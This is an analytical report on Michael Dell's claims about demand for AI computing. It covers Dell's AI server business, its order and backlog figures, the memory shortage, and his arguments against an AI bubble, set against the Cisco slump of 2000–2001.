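# Michael Dell on demand for AI computing, the data-center build-out and fears of a bubble

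## What does Dell sell to AI builders, and who speaks for the company?

Michael Dell is the founder, chairman and chief executive of Dell Technologies, a computer company based in Round Rock, Texas. He started it in 1984 in his dorm room at the University of Texas. The company became known for personal computers, which it still sells. In its fiscal year 2024 (roughly calendar 2023), it began selling AI servers, and it is now one of the largest suppliers of the servers that companies use to train and run AI models.

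That business has changed where Dell's revenue and operating income come from. Jeff Clarke, the chief operating officer, said the infrastructure division, which sells servers, storage and networking, grew from 38% of revenue in fiscal 2024 to 68% over the four quarters to October 2026. Its share of operating income rose from 54% to 83% (Burke, 2026, *Dell AI Backlog Hits $132.3B*).

Michael Dell's remarks on AI demand get attention because his company sees changes in demand early. It negotiates with data-center builders months before their spending appears in any company's financial results, and it buys enough chips and memory to notice a shortage quickly. His view of demand is therefore well informed, but it is far from neutral because he is also selling the equipment. It matters, then, which part of the market the company can see and who at Dell is describing it.

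### What Dell adds to the chips

An AI server is a computer built around graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which suit AI models because they perform many calculations at once. Dell reports these machines as "AI-optimized servers", separately from traditional servers, which rely on ordinary processors. It buys the GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and builds the rest of the system around them.

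Dell sells its biggest customers racks, cabinets in which dozens of GPUs work together, and connects the racks into clusters. At Dell Technologies' *2025 Securities Analyst Meeting* (October 2025), Clarke described a cluster with 110,000 GPUs in 27,500 computers, spread over 1,536 racks and linked by more than 6,000 network switches. That is four GPUs per computer and about 72 per rack. He said the cluster was running in about six weeks.

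Chips packed this tightly are hard to power and cool, and much of Dell's engineering goes into solving those problems. A standard data-center rack used to draw 10 to 12 kilowatts, Clarke said. Dell's first designs for whole racks of AI servers drew 120, its 2025 designs drew more than 200, and he expected racks of 500 kilowatts and eventually a megawatt. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so Dell designs liquid cooling, including the cold plates that sit against the chips, the manifolds that distribute the liquid and the sensors that detect leaks. It also designs the shelves that supply power to the rack and tests software updates, which a large cluster may need weekly or even daily.

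Speed of installation is also a selling point, because a company that rents out computing earns nothing from a GPU until it works. In October 2025 Clarke said a rack was running 24 to 36 hours after it arrived. By November 2026, when Dell Technologies (2026) published its third-quarter results, he was claiming six hours, which he credited to testing the complete rack before it ships. Dell also offers customers financing through what Clarke called "our bank".

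All of this comes from the seller. Profit margins give a rough outside check on how much the extra work is worth, and they are thin. When Samik Chatterjee, a JPMorgan analyst, asked about margins on AI servers at the October 2025 meeting, Clarke confirmed that they were in the mid-single digits and said they would stay there. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Dell's AI boom is real, but so is the profit margin hit*, reported that analysts were debating whether AI servers will become a durable source of profit or Dell is becoming a packager of expensive Nvidia systems. Dell's overall gross margin had fallen to 18.1%, and the company named AI servers as the cause. James Fish of Piper Sandler was less worried, arguing that a lower percentage does harm only if growth stops adding dollars of gross profit.

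The next quarter's results favored Fish. On its September 2026 earnings call, Dell Technologies (2026) reported that gross margin had recovered to 21.1% and gross profit had risen 78% in dollars. AI servers still pulled the margin down, and in its guidance the company described margins as rising only when the effect of the AI mix was excluded. AI server revenue is evidence of demand, but each dollar of it earns Dell much less profit than a dollar of storage revenue would.

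Nvidia could also take over more of the work. Mark Newman, an analyst at Bernstein, raised this possibility on the November 2025 earnings call of Dell Technologies (2025). Clarke replied that Dell's contribution starts at the level of the complete rack and would last "for the next several cycles easily", since denser racks are harder to engineer. That is plausible for cooling and installation, but it is a forecast by Dell, which has the most to lose if it is wrong.

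### Who buys, and who mostly does not

Dell sorts its AI customers into three groups. One group is neoclouds, newer cloud companies that rent out AI computing, which Dell's executives have also called "Tier 2" cloud providers. The best-known is CoreWeave, which in July 2025 received the first rack that Dell shipped with Nvidia's GB300 chips. Clarke has named both CoreWeave and xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk, as buyers of very large clusters. xAI builds its own models, so the term "neocloud" fits it only loosely, but its purchases are similar to CoreWeave's in size and in how much custom engineering they need. Dell assigns teams of engineers, which it calls pods, to its largest customers, and these teams apply what they learn from one round of purchases to the next.

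Dell calls governments and national projects "sovereigns". In October 2025, Clarke gave as examples the US Department of Energy's NERSC-10 supercomputer and work with G42 of Abu Dhabi and the British company Nscale. These buyers want clusters about as large as those the neoclouds want, and many also want to keep data and models under national control.

Enterprises, meaning ordinary companies, are the most numerous group of customers, but each usually buys far less. The railroad CSX uses Dell servers to analyze data at the trackside and reduce the risk at crossings. The trading firm Hudson River Trading runs its market models on liquid-cooled Dell machines. Dell counted more than 3,000 enterprise AI customers in October 2025. By November 2026, it reported more than 7,500 customers for its "AI Factory", a package of servers, storage, software and services.

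A customer count shows little about how much these companies use AI. Arthur Lewis, who runs the infrastructure division, told the Dell Technologies meeting that enterprises have to put their data in order before the equipment becomes useful, and that this takes "a lot more than people thought two years ago". Many enterprises were still running trials. Dell has a financial reason to want them to move to full use, because it earns better margins on sales to enterprises than on sales to neoclouds.

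The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are mostly missing from this list. Chatterjee asked about them, describing a parallel market in which suppliers make custom machines for hyperscalers, some around the hyperscalers' own chips. Clarke answered that selling to them directly "has not been an opportunity for us to date", although he thought that rising complexity might create one. He did not say why there had been no opportunity, but the likely reason is that hyperscalers employ their own hardware designers and so have less need of the engineering that Dell charges for. Clarke did say that they use some of this equipment, presumably by renting it from neoclouds.

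Dell's order book is a partial sample of AI spending. It excludes most of what the richest buyers purchase directly, and it is weighted heavily toward neoclouds, many of which depend on lenders and investors to pay for their equipment. Dell evidently takes that financing risk seriously. Clarke said in November 2026 that the company vets each order for the customer's access to capital, land and power.

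### From pipeline to revenue

Dell's statements about AI servers repeatedly use four measures, which describe the same purchase at different stages. Suppose that a neocloud wants several thousand GPUs for a building that will open next year. While the neocloud discusses designs with Dell, Dell counts the possible sale in its pipeline, which covers deals it might win over the next five quarters. Some of these discussions have required upwards of 50 different designs, Clarke said on the September 2026 call. The neocloud has not committed to anything yet, and it may be asking Dell's competitors to bid on the same cluster, in which case several companies have the same project in their pipelines.

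When the neocloud commits to buy, Dell books an order. The value of that order then stays in the backlog until delivery, which may be quick or may take many months. Sometimes Dell is waiting for parts. Sometimes the customer is not ready: on the August 2025 earnings call of Dell Technologies (2025), Clarke explained that many deliveries depended on finished buildings and on the installation of power and cooling. Once Dell delivers the racks, their value leaves the backlog and becomes revenue. (In 2025 Dell's executives usually spoke of "shipments" of AI servers, and they used the word almost interchangeably with revenue.)

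If nobody cancels and no prices change, the arithmetic is simple:

closing backlog = opening backlog + orders − revenue

Dell's AI server orders and shipments can move in opposite directions, as they did between two quarters in 2025. In the quarter that Dell reported in August, it took $5.6 billion of orders and shipped $8.2 billion of AI servers, a record at the time, so the backlog shrank by $2.6 billion to $11.7 billion. In the quarter that it reported in November, it took $12.3 billion of orders and shipped $5.6 billion, so the backlog grew to $18.4 billion. Clarke called this demand "lumpy", and a single quarter of either measure is poor evidence of a trend.

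Backlog is the easiest of the four to misread because it grows when customers want more, but also when Dell cannot get components or a customer's building is late. At the end of October 2026 it stood at $132.3 billion, about six times that quarter's AI server revenue. Burke reported that Clarke told analysts no customers had rescheduled. That is reassuring about the orders so far, but it doesn't show whether customers will still want the last of those machines when Dell is ready to deliver them.

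The pipeline is an even less firm measure of demand. Dell publishes no figure for it and says only that it is "multiples" of the backlog. Adding the measures together would overstate demand, because the same server may be in the pipeline in spring, in orders by summer, in backlog through the autumn and in revenue by winter. In its guidance, the company's forecast of its own results, Dell estimates how much of the backlog and any new orders it will deliver in a given period.

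Those periods follow Dell's fiscal year, which ends on a Friday around the end of January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026, or FY26, closed on January 30, 2026, and FY27 runs to January 29, 2027, according to Dell Technologies' *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. The first quarter of FY27 ended on May 1, 2026, the date on Dell Technologies' *Form 10-Q* (2026), and the third ended on October 30. Dell usually reports results about a month after a quarter closes. Readers can misdate a quarter by almost a year if they take its label for a calendar date. For example, a transcript headed "Q3 2026" records a call in November 2025 about sales from August through October 2025.

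### Whose forecasts are they?

Dell gives most of its numerical forecasts on earnings calls, through executives other than Michael Dell. The participant list for August 2025 names Clarke and Yvonne McGill, then the chief financial officer. The November 2025 list names Clarke and McGill's successor, David Kennedy. At the start of the September 2026 call, the head of investor relations introduced Clarke, Kennedy and a third executive, Tyler Johnson. Michael Dell was not listed or introduced on any of these calls. The November 2026 results release also quotes Clarke and Kennedy.

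Michael Dell speaks mainly at analyst meetings, investor conferences and trade events, on television, and on X. The October 2025 analyst meeting shows how he, Kennedy and Clarke divide the work. Dell opened with the broad case, calling the market for intelligence "probably the biggest market that was ever created". He also gave one company target, growth in earnings per share of at least 15% a year, but left the details to Kennedy, who gave the revenue target. Clarke handled the industry figures.

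Anyone quoting "Dell" on AI demand has to check who was speaking, because several people may contribute to a single answer. When Newman asked Michael Dell whether customers might soon pause to digest what they had bought, he passed the question to Lewis, then added a view of his own before Clarke took over. The official transcript also mistakenly repeats one of Michael Dell's answers, about keeping the company's businesses together, inside the next analyst's question.

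In August 2025, McGill gave the company's forecast that it would ship $20 billion of AI servers in FY26. It would be wrong to attribute that forecast to Michael Dell unless he repeated the figure himself. As chief executive he answers for the company's guidance, and a good record there would suggest that the company understands its order book. But guidance looks only a few quarters ahead and rests largely on orders already in hand. Accurate guidance is therefore weak evidence for his own claims, which tend to concern the whole industry over many years.

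Michael Dell has a very large financial stake in being right, or being believed, about demand for AI computing. On April 27, 2026, he held about 265.7 million shares, or 40.9% of Dell's common stock, according to a Dell Technologies filing. That figure includes 2.7 million shares owned by the Michael & Susan Dell Foundation but excludes a further 4.8% of the company held in a trust for his wife. The next largest holder, the investment firm Silver Lake, had 7.4%.

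Each dollar on the share price changes the value of a holding that size by about $266 million. The company paid an average of $401 a share when it bought back stock in the quarter it reported in September 2026. After the November results, the shares traded at $299. If Michael Dell had sold nothing since April, his holding was worth about $27 billion less at that price than at $401. In June, Osmonbekov had put Michael Dell's net worth at $217 billion and attributed its rise to the surging share price.

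Michael Dell has an interest in sales as well as in the share price. When he says in public that supply is short, the remark can bring in orders, because customers who believe AI servers will stay scarce have a reason to order early.

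## Why does Michael Dell expect demand for computing to outrun supply?

Michael Dell expects demand for computing to outrun supply because AI models keep changing in ways that make them use more computing, and most companies have hardly begun to use them. The factories and power plants needed to supply that computing take years to build. In April 2026 he said that demand for tokens was "in excess of the supply, by a lot", according to Semafor's *Token demand makes an AI bubble unlikely, says Michael Dell* (2026). He has offered the shortage as a reason to doubt that AI is in a bubble.

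### From single answers to agents

In his opening speech at the October 2025 analyst meeting, Michael Dell linked rising demand to changes in how AI systems work. Language models began as "one-shot" systems, which answer in a single pass. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, came next, along with agents, which also take action. Several agents can now share a complicated job. He said all this would require "a whole lot more compute and data storage and networking", according to Dell Technologies' transcript.

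Better models need more equipment because they use more tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads or produces. Suppose an employee asks about a contract. A one-shot model reads it and writes a few hundred tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. An agent told to renegotiate the contract also reads old correspondence, drafts a letter, checks it against company policy and revises it, rereading much of the material at each stage. Every token takes calculation and memory, and the agent needs its documents in storage that it can reach over a network. According to Dell, Clarke said at the company's May 2026 conference that token use for reasoning alone had risen 320-fold, and he described a group of Dell engineers who had used a month's tokens in hours.

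Michael Dell thinks most companies have yet to add much to this demand. In October 2025 he said that leading enterprises were seeing strong returns while "the other 90%" were still figuring AI out. That November, Burke (2026) asked him in *Michael Dell On ‘Being Super Committed’ To The Channel* whether enterprise demand had changed. He replied that enterprises are still early with agents ("We're on the way to the stadium"). Giving staff a chatbot or a coding assistant is only a first step, he said, and rebuilding a company's workflows around agents takes far more computing and storage.

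He had used a similar image before. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Direct from Michael Dell*, the interviewer noted that he had recently described generative AI as "merely in the pregame". The interview is undated, but it is from 2024, since it compares current AI adoption with 2023 and looks ahead to the October issue of the magazine's 60th-anniversary year.

Taken literally, Dell's remarks put the game further off in 2026 than in 2024. They don't contradict each other, because he was talking about generative AI in general in 2024 and about agents inside companies in 2026. But nobody can test a forecast like this if its starting point moves with each new type of AI.

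His adoption figures are a little more useful. Dell's *The Road to an AI Revolution* recounts that in his May 2025 keynote he counted more than 2,500 AI Factory customers and thought there could eventually be millions. A year later the count had doubled to more than 5,000, which is fast growth from a very small base. He also said in the keynote that about 85% of enterprises planned to move generative AI work onto their own premises within 24 months. He repeated both figures five months later, in October.

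Low adoption of agents can mean that much demand is still to come, or that many companies have looked at the cost and decided to wait. SiliconANGLE (2026) saw an adoption gap behind the talk of agents at Dell's 2026 conference, and found Michael Dell's keynote vague about when running AI on a company's own equipment is cheaper than renting it. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) is closer to his view. The bank expects business use of agents to overtake consumer use, though it thinks organizational problems will slow companies down.

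### Does cheaper AI need more computing?

Using more tokens doesn't necessarily mean spending more on servers, because each token keeps getting cheaper. According to Dell (2026), an account of Michael Dell's May 2026 keynote, the computing cost of a token is falling 80% a year, token use will grow 3,400% by 2030, and yearly spending on AI infrastructure could reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by then.

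The first two numbers do not lead to the third. Growth of 3,400% is a 35-fold increase. If a token costs a fifth as much each year, then after four years the total cost of all tokens, compared with the starting level, is

35 × (1/5)⁴ = 35/625 ≈ 0.06

That is a fall of about 94%. Token use would have to rise 625-fold to keep spending level. Goldman Sachs expects agents to raise token use 24-fold by 2030, which is also far too little. Perhaps costs will stop falling so quickly, or the token forecasts are much too low. Much of the spending may also go on training new models, which a count of customers' tokens can miss. Any of these could support the $3 trillion figure, but they are different forecasts, and Dell does not choose between them.

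Investors faced the same problem in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said matched OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly built for far less money. Microsoft's shares fell, but Rogelberg (2025), in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*, reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was optimistic. His response revived interest in the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains that this requires demand to respond strongly to price. After an 80% price cut, for example, use must grow more than fivefold before total spending rises.

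Clarke made the company's version of the argument on Dell's results call a month after R1 appeared. CRN's *Dell Technologies Expects To Sell $15B In AI Servers This Year* quotes him as saying that reasoning models "will consume more computational capability". GuruFocus's transcript (2025) shows Clarke, McGill and Johnson being introduced at the start of the call, so the remark should not be credited to Michael Dell. The company's orders since then fit Clarke's view.

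Cost can still limit how much AI companies use. In ITPro's *Dell Technologies World 2026* (2026), a podcast discussion of the conference, one speaker recalled reports that Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April or early May and that this was prompting a rethink. The speaker thought such bills might help Dell by pushing companies toward their own hardware. Uber's spending is good evidence of demand, but whether a company in that position raises its budget or limits its employees' AI use depends on how much that use earns.

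### What buyers get for the money

Michael Dell argues that AI earns companies enough for them to look beyond their technology budgets. At a Goldman Sachs conference on September 9, 2026, he said that chief executives and heads of business lines now see AI as a way to compete, so the decision is leaving "the traditional budget discussion". This matters to his forecast because companies generally spend far more on wages than on computers. He also appeals to fear, warning in SiliconANGLE's *Enterprise AI is ready* (2026), an interview by a paid media partner of Dell's conference, that a company that fails to change "might not be a business in a few years".

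In October 2025 he had applied the argument to the whole world economy. He put world output at $114 trillion, about two-thirds of it in services and knowledge work. He cited a projection that AI would add $15 trillion by 2030 and bring the total to $150 trillion. (The other $21 trillion would have to come from ordinary growth.) He named no source for the $15 trillion figure, which he had also used in his May keynote. It probably comes from a 2017 estimate by the accounting firm PwC, which put the gain at up to $15.7 trillion in 2030. If so, the projection is older than ChatGPT and isn't based on evidence about agents.

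Even if the $15 trillion figure for the gain in output is right, the companies paying for the computing could not spend all of it on servers, because some will go to consumers through lower prices. Infrastructure spending of $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year would equal 20% to 27% of the total gain.

His September 2026 example, which CRN's *Dell CEO Michael Dell* reported, is easier to check. Where a company had 200 people doing a job, he said, it can now have 50 people and $10 million of AI, at half the cost and with better results. He gave no figure for pay, but the other numbers imply one. If *w* is the yearly cost of a worker, then

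50*w* + $10 million = ½ × 200*w*

and *w* is $200,000. The job used to cost $40 million. It now costs $20 million, half for people and half for AI.

That would be a reasonable cost for a well-paid American engineer, including benefits, but it is far too high for most office workers. At $100,000 each, the same change cuts the bill from $20 million to $15 million, a saving of a quarter. At about $67,000 each ($10 million divided by the 150 workers who leave), the company saves nothing. The example also omits severance pay, the work of organizing data and the time remaining staff spend checking the agents' work.

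It is an illustration, and he named no company. To show that such savings are typical, researchers would need before-and-after accounts from many companies, including those whose projects failed. The accounts would need to give the full cost of the same work at the same quality and show that the work had not moved to contractors or another department. A comparison with similar companies that cut jobs without AI would also help, since some of the 150 may have been unnecessary anyway.

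The limited evidence suggests that gains from AI are uneven. Clarke said in May 2026 that in almost every company using AI, roughly 5% of people produce 95% of the value. Michael Dell said in October 2025 that a company looking for "an AI thing to plug into your company" would probably fail, because it first has to simplify its processes and bring its data together.

The example is also hard to reconcile with his earlier assurances about jobs. In the 2024 interview he said that AI would "augment humans, not replace them", and he took the same position in TechRadar's *Dell CEO says AI can make us “more effective as a species”* (2025). In the 2026 example, three-quarters of the workers leave the job, and the entire saving comes from their pay. A company could move those 150 people to new work, but then its wage bill would not fall, and the benefit would depend on what they produced next.

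### From power to memory

In October 2025 Michael Dell said electricity was limiting how fast Dell's customers could meet demand for computing. Customers were using their machines as soon as they arrived, he said in SiliconANGLE's *Michael Dell on the unstoppable rise of AI factories* (2025), but were "usually gated by power availability to the building". He thought this could last for a long time because power generation is slow to build. He told the television channel CNBC much the same, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Billionaire PC tycoon Michael Dell is riding the AI gold rush* (2025). Customers could be short of power and still use machines on arrival if they take delivery only once a building has power, which is how Clarke had explained late deliveries that August. Michael Dell was passing on what customers told him, and he gave no figures for grid capacity or connection times.

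He was much less worried about memory. At the analyst meeting that week, Mehdi Hosseini of the trading firm Susquehanna said that disk-drive makers were talking of being sold out for two years and that he did not hear of component makers rushing to add factory space. He asked what Dell would do about it. Michael Dell answered that the company's scale and long relationships with suppliers made it "very comfortable in our ability to secure the supply we need".

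A year later, a shortage of memory was limiting Dell's deliveries. In October 2026 Michael Dell told the *Wall Street Journal* that demand was not what held the company back, according to a summary in *戴尔CEO预警：2027年内存短缺情况将进一步恶化* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Dell had about $95 billion of undelivered AI server orders. Hosseini had seen the danger before Michael Dell did. Michael Dell had been talking about his own company's access to parts, and it may well have done better than its competitors, but "very comfortable" was too confident.

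The change does not mean that the power problem has gone away. A data center can run only as much equipment as its scarcest input allows, so a building may have spare electricity only because its servers are late. If more memory becomes available, power could become the limit again.

### "25 × 25" and the forecast for 2027

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. The servers around them also need ordinary working memory, called DRAM, and both kinds of memory are scarce.

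Michael Dell described the growth in demand as "25 × 25" on a Bank of America call in April 2026. MarketBeat's *Dell Technologies CEO Michael Dell Sees AI Servers Scaling to $50B* is a machine-written summary of the call, so it is better evidence for his numbers than for his exact reasoning. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of HBM, he said, current chips have 288, and future ones could have one or two terabytes. Two terabytes is 25 times 80 gigabytes. If the number of chips also rises 25-fold, the world needs 25 × 25 = 625 times as much of this memory. (That this matches the 625 in the token calculation is a coincidence.)

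Figures support only the increase in memory per chip, which had reached 3.6-fold by April, not 25-fold. The summary gives no date for the two-terabyte chip and no basis for expecting 25 times as many chips. The two increases also affect each other, because designers add memory so that each chip can do more work, and a customer with bigger chips may need fewer of them. Multiplying the two increases explains why memory makers cannot easily keep up, but 625 is not a sound forecast.

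Dell said that a new memory plant takes about four years to build and that a weak market in 2023 had left manufacturers cautious. At the September conference, he said that models had gone from basic language models to reasoning to agents "well within the time frame required to build a new semiconductor fab", or chip factory. A manufacturer planning its 2026 output several years earlier could not have allowed for agents. He therefore expected a "structural shortage" that would be "probably worse in 2027 than in 2026", and in October he said that significant new capacity would not arrive until 2029 or 2030.

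IT之家 reported that memory prices had risen almost 500% in 12 months, which supports Michael Dell's view that demand exceeds supply now. Forecasts of how long the shortage will last are less reliable. The chief executive of Micron expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and his counterpart at SK hynix expects a shortage until 2030, but both companies make memory and benefit when customers fear running out. Goldman Sachs predicted in May 2026 that chips would be short for another 12 to 18 months, or until between May and November 2027. That forecast supports Michael Dell's expectations for much of 2027 but not his later dates.

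Some extra memory supply may also come before 2029. TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028* cited forecasts from Counterpoint Research and TrendForce that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT would expand sharply, and said the company could double its output by 2028. Most of that memory will probably stay in China, but it could ease the shortage elsewhere somewhat if Chinese customers buy less from foreign suppliers.

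High prices ought to reduce demand as well. Michael Dell said in September that customers go through "five stages of grief" about a price rise and then accept it, because having no equipment would be worse. This is plausible for a company that needs servers now, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that buyers use far more AI when it gets cheaper. If they do, memory at nearly six times its earlier price should make them use less. Both claims can be true only if new chips cut the cost of a token faster than memory prices raise it. Dell says that its servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips cut that cost to a tenth of the previous generation's, which would be enough if customers get close to that reduction.

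Higher memory prices also make Dell's sales a worse measure of how much computing its customers want, because revenue can rise faster than the number of machines sold. Barclays attributed a considerable part of the growth in Dell's FY27 guidance to memory prices, according to 金融界's *戴尔CEO迈克尔·戴尔称，内存短缺远未结束，约950亿美元AI服务器订单交付受限* (2026).

Fear of shortages also leads some customers to order earlier. In April Michael Dell acknowledged "some pull forward", or customers buying earlier than planned, although he thought others might wait for prices to settle. C.R. Howdyshell, who runs the Dell reseller Advizex, said in September that planning for shortages was leading some customers to buy early and that this would affect spending in 2027. Dell encourages early planning. *AI supply chain strain means Dell wants buyers planning earlier* (Faye, 2026) reports that Dell executive David Schmoock said buyers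 who plan ahead can avoid delays of up to 120 days. A customer who orders early for this reason adds to Dell's current backlog without needing more computing than before.

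## What has he said when asked about an AI bubble?

Since October 2025, Michael Dell has said that he sees no AI bubble but is sure the industry will eventually build too many data centers. In April 2026 he added that he saw no such excess coming "in the next couple of years".

People use "bubble" to describe several worries, and he treats them differently. He denies that AI is in a bubble now, meaning that investment or share prices are far above what later returns can justify. He expects digestion periods, when customers stop buying while they put earlier purchases to use, but says he sees no sign of one. He accepts that overbuilding will come, though not soon. The difference between the last two matters to investors because a digestion period may last only a few quarters, while overbuilding can ruin companies that borrowed to build.

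### His answers from 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, Michael Dell was explaining slow PC sales. Goldman (2024), in *Michael Dell says adoption of AI PCs is ‘definitely delayed’*, reported that he thought companies would eventually replace their old machines and that only the timing was uncertain. Sales of AI servers were not slow, and he said the 49 largest economies after the United States "all need" their own AI systems. The article does not include a question about a bubble.

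Dell was asked about a bubble on October 7, 2025, the day his company raised its long-term growth targets. He told CNBC that he would worry if customers were buying without a real need, but "we don't see that at all", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He added, "I'm sure at some point there'll be too many of these things built", but he saw no signs of that either.

At the analyst meeting the same day, Mark Newman of Bernstein asked what "signposts" the executives used to judge whether customers were about to pause. Arthur Lewis, the head of the infrastructure division, said he saw no slowdown over the next 12 to 18 months. He added that the previous quarter's shipments "really didn't even dent" the pipeline, which is weak evidence because customers can leave the pipeline without penalty. Michael Dell said that infrastructure had gone through digestion cycles before and that he was "sure" there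 would be more, but that the growth in tokens showed no sign of one, according to the transcript from Dell Technologies.

His answers became bolder the following spring. On April 14, 2026, at a conference held by the news site Semafor, he said "it would be hard for there to be a bubble right now" because supply was so short. At a dinner later, Semafor reported, he said that "the markets always overcorrect and there will be too much", but not within a couple of years. That was a forecast to about April 2028, whereas in October he had described what he could see. He did not say how to measure "too much".

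That month he also took a question from Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America about whether the hyperscalers could sustain their spending. "It's certainly not decelerating," he replied, and pointed to $64 billion of orders Dell had taken in the past year, according to MarketBeat. Those orders show that demand was growing but not whether the buyers could sustain it, and few of them came from hyperscalers.

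By September 2026 the shortage was a reason to doubt that all the demand was real, because customers who fear shortages may order more than they need. Michael Dell told the Goldman Sachs conference that his company watches closely for double orders and idle equipment, but "we don't see that", CRN reported. He said the "integrity" of the company's information about demand was the best in the industry.

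### How useful are the warning signs?

Clarke told Newman that in a digestion period "orders are canceled, projects are delayed, spending slows down", and that none of these was happening. Dell's executives have publicly described five such signs in all, including the two Michael Dell named in September, unused machines and double orders.

Cancellations and slower spending are easy to recognize, but they appear only after customers have changed their minds, so not seeing them now is weak evidence about demand over the next year.

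Delays are harder to interpret. Dell's deliveries were already slipping in 2025 when customers' buildings were not ready, and Lewis told the analysts that the timing of deals depended on "technology readiness with factory readiness". A customer that asks for its racks three months late may be waiting for a transformer or a lender, but it has an incentive to mention only the transformer.

Unused machines would be better evidence because they would show that customers had bought more than they could use. Dell can look for them directly at some sites. Michael Dell said in the 2024 interview that his company had a big team "resident in the facility" at xAI's supercomputer in Memphis. Elsewhere it presumably relies more on what customers report. But a busy machine can still lose money if the company renting it pays too little to cover its cost.

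Double orders are the hardest for Dell to detect, since the duplicate is placed with a competitor. Michael Dell answers that the company works directly with its customers: "we see what the actual demand is from the end customers". That is a fair point about a bank or a railroad that buys servers for its own use, but it is much less convincing for a neocloud, whose end customers are the companies that rent its machines. Dell can see what the neocloud orders and ask about its contracts, but it doesn't see how much computing those companies will want in two years.

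### Does a shortage rule out a bubble?

Michael Dell's argument at the Semafor conference does count against one kind of excess, which is idle machines. If customers want more machines than the industry can make and use each one as soon as it arrives, few can be idle now. But a bubble depends on later returns, and buyers competing for scarce equipment can still pay more than it will ever earn them.

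A shortage can also inflate the orders that seem to prove it. Suppose that customers need 100 racks a quarter and suppliers can deliver only 80. For simplicity, suppose also that unfilled orders lapse at the end of each quarter. Customers who ordered 100 racks receive 80% of what they asked for. Next time they order 125, hoping to get 100. Suppliers still have 80 racks, which is now only 64% of orders, so in the following quarter customers order 100 ÷ 0.64, or about 156. In general,

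next quarter's orders = 100 ÷ (80 ÷ this quarter's orders) = 1.25 × this quarter's orders

Orders grow by 25% a quarter even though nobody needs more racks than before. If suppliers then manage to deliver 100, customers can stop padding their orders, and orders fall 36%, from 156 to 100. A supplier that had expanded to meet orders for 156 would be in serious trouble.

Something like this happened to Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic. For much of 2000 it was short of components. Customers waited months for some products, and some placed duplicate orders. Cisco built up inventory and committed to buying parts in advance. Then investors stopped funding many of the young telecom and internet companies that were buying its equipment. Cisco's sales fell by about 30%, from about $6.7 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2001 to about $4.7 billion in the next,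 and it took a charge of about $2.25 billion for excess inventory.

Cisco's executives had been right about the internet, and traffic kept growing quickly during the slump. But customers had already bought enough equipment for several years of growth, and many had paid for it with money they could not raise again. Twenty years later, Cisco's shares were still below their 2000 peak. This weakens Michael Dell's use of token growth as evidence, because Cisco could have cited traffic growth in the same way in 2000.

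Dell has some protection against being left with unused parts that Cisco lacked. Michael Dell told Bank of America that the company makes no supply commitments "until we have actual orders" and generally buys no material before a customer sends a purchase order. Dell can still end up with unused parts if customers cancel after it has bought them, but it is less likely to buy parts for orders that never come.

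Duplicate orders are also harder to place for large AI clusters than they were for Cisco's standard products. The customer has to work through a custom design with each supplier, and the cluster needs a particular building with enough power. Dell checks that its customers have land and power, which should catch a company that orders more racks than its sites can hold. The check is less useful when a customer shows the same site to Dell and a competitor. Nvidia is better placed to notice the duplication because it sells chips to both.

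For these reasons, double ordering is probably a bigger danger in PCs and ordinary servers. In April Michael Dell acknowledged "some pull forward", which fits this view. He was talking about how customers react to rising prices, and his examples were old PCs and older servers, so quoting the remark as an admission about AI servers would be misleading. Buying early also differs from double ordering, because the customer needs the machine and the sale is taken from a later period.

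Still, he has described the conditions in which customers pad their orders. In April he mentioned "panic phone calls" from some customers, and in September he said customers were asking whether Dell could supply them for the next year or two. He enjoys these conditions because Dell can get parts when smaller competitors can't, and he has called a supply problem "the Super Bowl for us". In September he also said chip makers value Dell as a buyer that will take their output through every market cycle, so he evidently expects the cycles to continue.

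### Where the money comes from

Cisco's customers failed mainly because they ran out of money. Neoclouds depend on lenders and investors too, and so do many of the AI developers that rent their machines. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions one of the largest such commitments, OpenAI's five-year, $300 billion cloud deal with Oracle, which averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was far below that when the companies signed, so the deal depended on very fast growth or on investors covering the difference.

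Demand of this sort would pass every test on Dell's list, because the customer places one order, pays for it, takes delivery on time and runs the machines day and night. The problem would become visible only when the funding stopped. The most serious weakness in Michael Dell's case is that the signs he watches show whether customers use the equipment, but not whether that use earns enough to pay for it, which is what a bubble depends on.

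Dell's vetting of orders deals more directly with whether buyers can pay. According to Dell Technologies, it checks each buyer's access to capital as well as what Clarke called "customer quality". That is a sensible precaution, but buyers can show access to capital most easily when investors are enthusiastic. A neocloud that could raise the money in September may not be able to when its racks are ready.

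Dell takes a related risk when it finances customers that, in Clarke's words, "need the financing help or support". Cisco also financed some of its customers. A supplier that keeps such a loan on its own books can lose money on a sale long after delivering the equipment.

Governments are less exposed to investor sentiment, which makes them valuable customers for Dell in a downturn. In April 2026 Michael Dell said that each of the 25 largest economies had some sovereign AI project underway. He included projects run by telecom companies and other affiliated businesses, and a project does not necessarily mean that anyone has placed an order.

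On October 8, 2025, the day after Michael Dell's CNBC interview, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share valuations "appear stretched". It said that, with the stock market more concentrated than ever in a few companies, prices could fall if AI's effects disappointed. This doesn't contradict what Dell had said, because every data center could be full while the shares of the companies that own and supply them cost too much.

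By July 2026 the same doubt applied to Dell's own shares. The broker XTB (2026) put their price that month at roughly 30 to 35 times the earnings that analysts expected over the coming year, far above the level for traditional PC makers such as HP. XTB thought investors paying this premium were assuming that investment in AI servers would continue for many years, whereas Michael Dell had vouched for about two.

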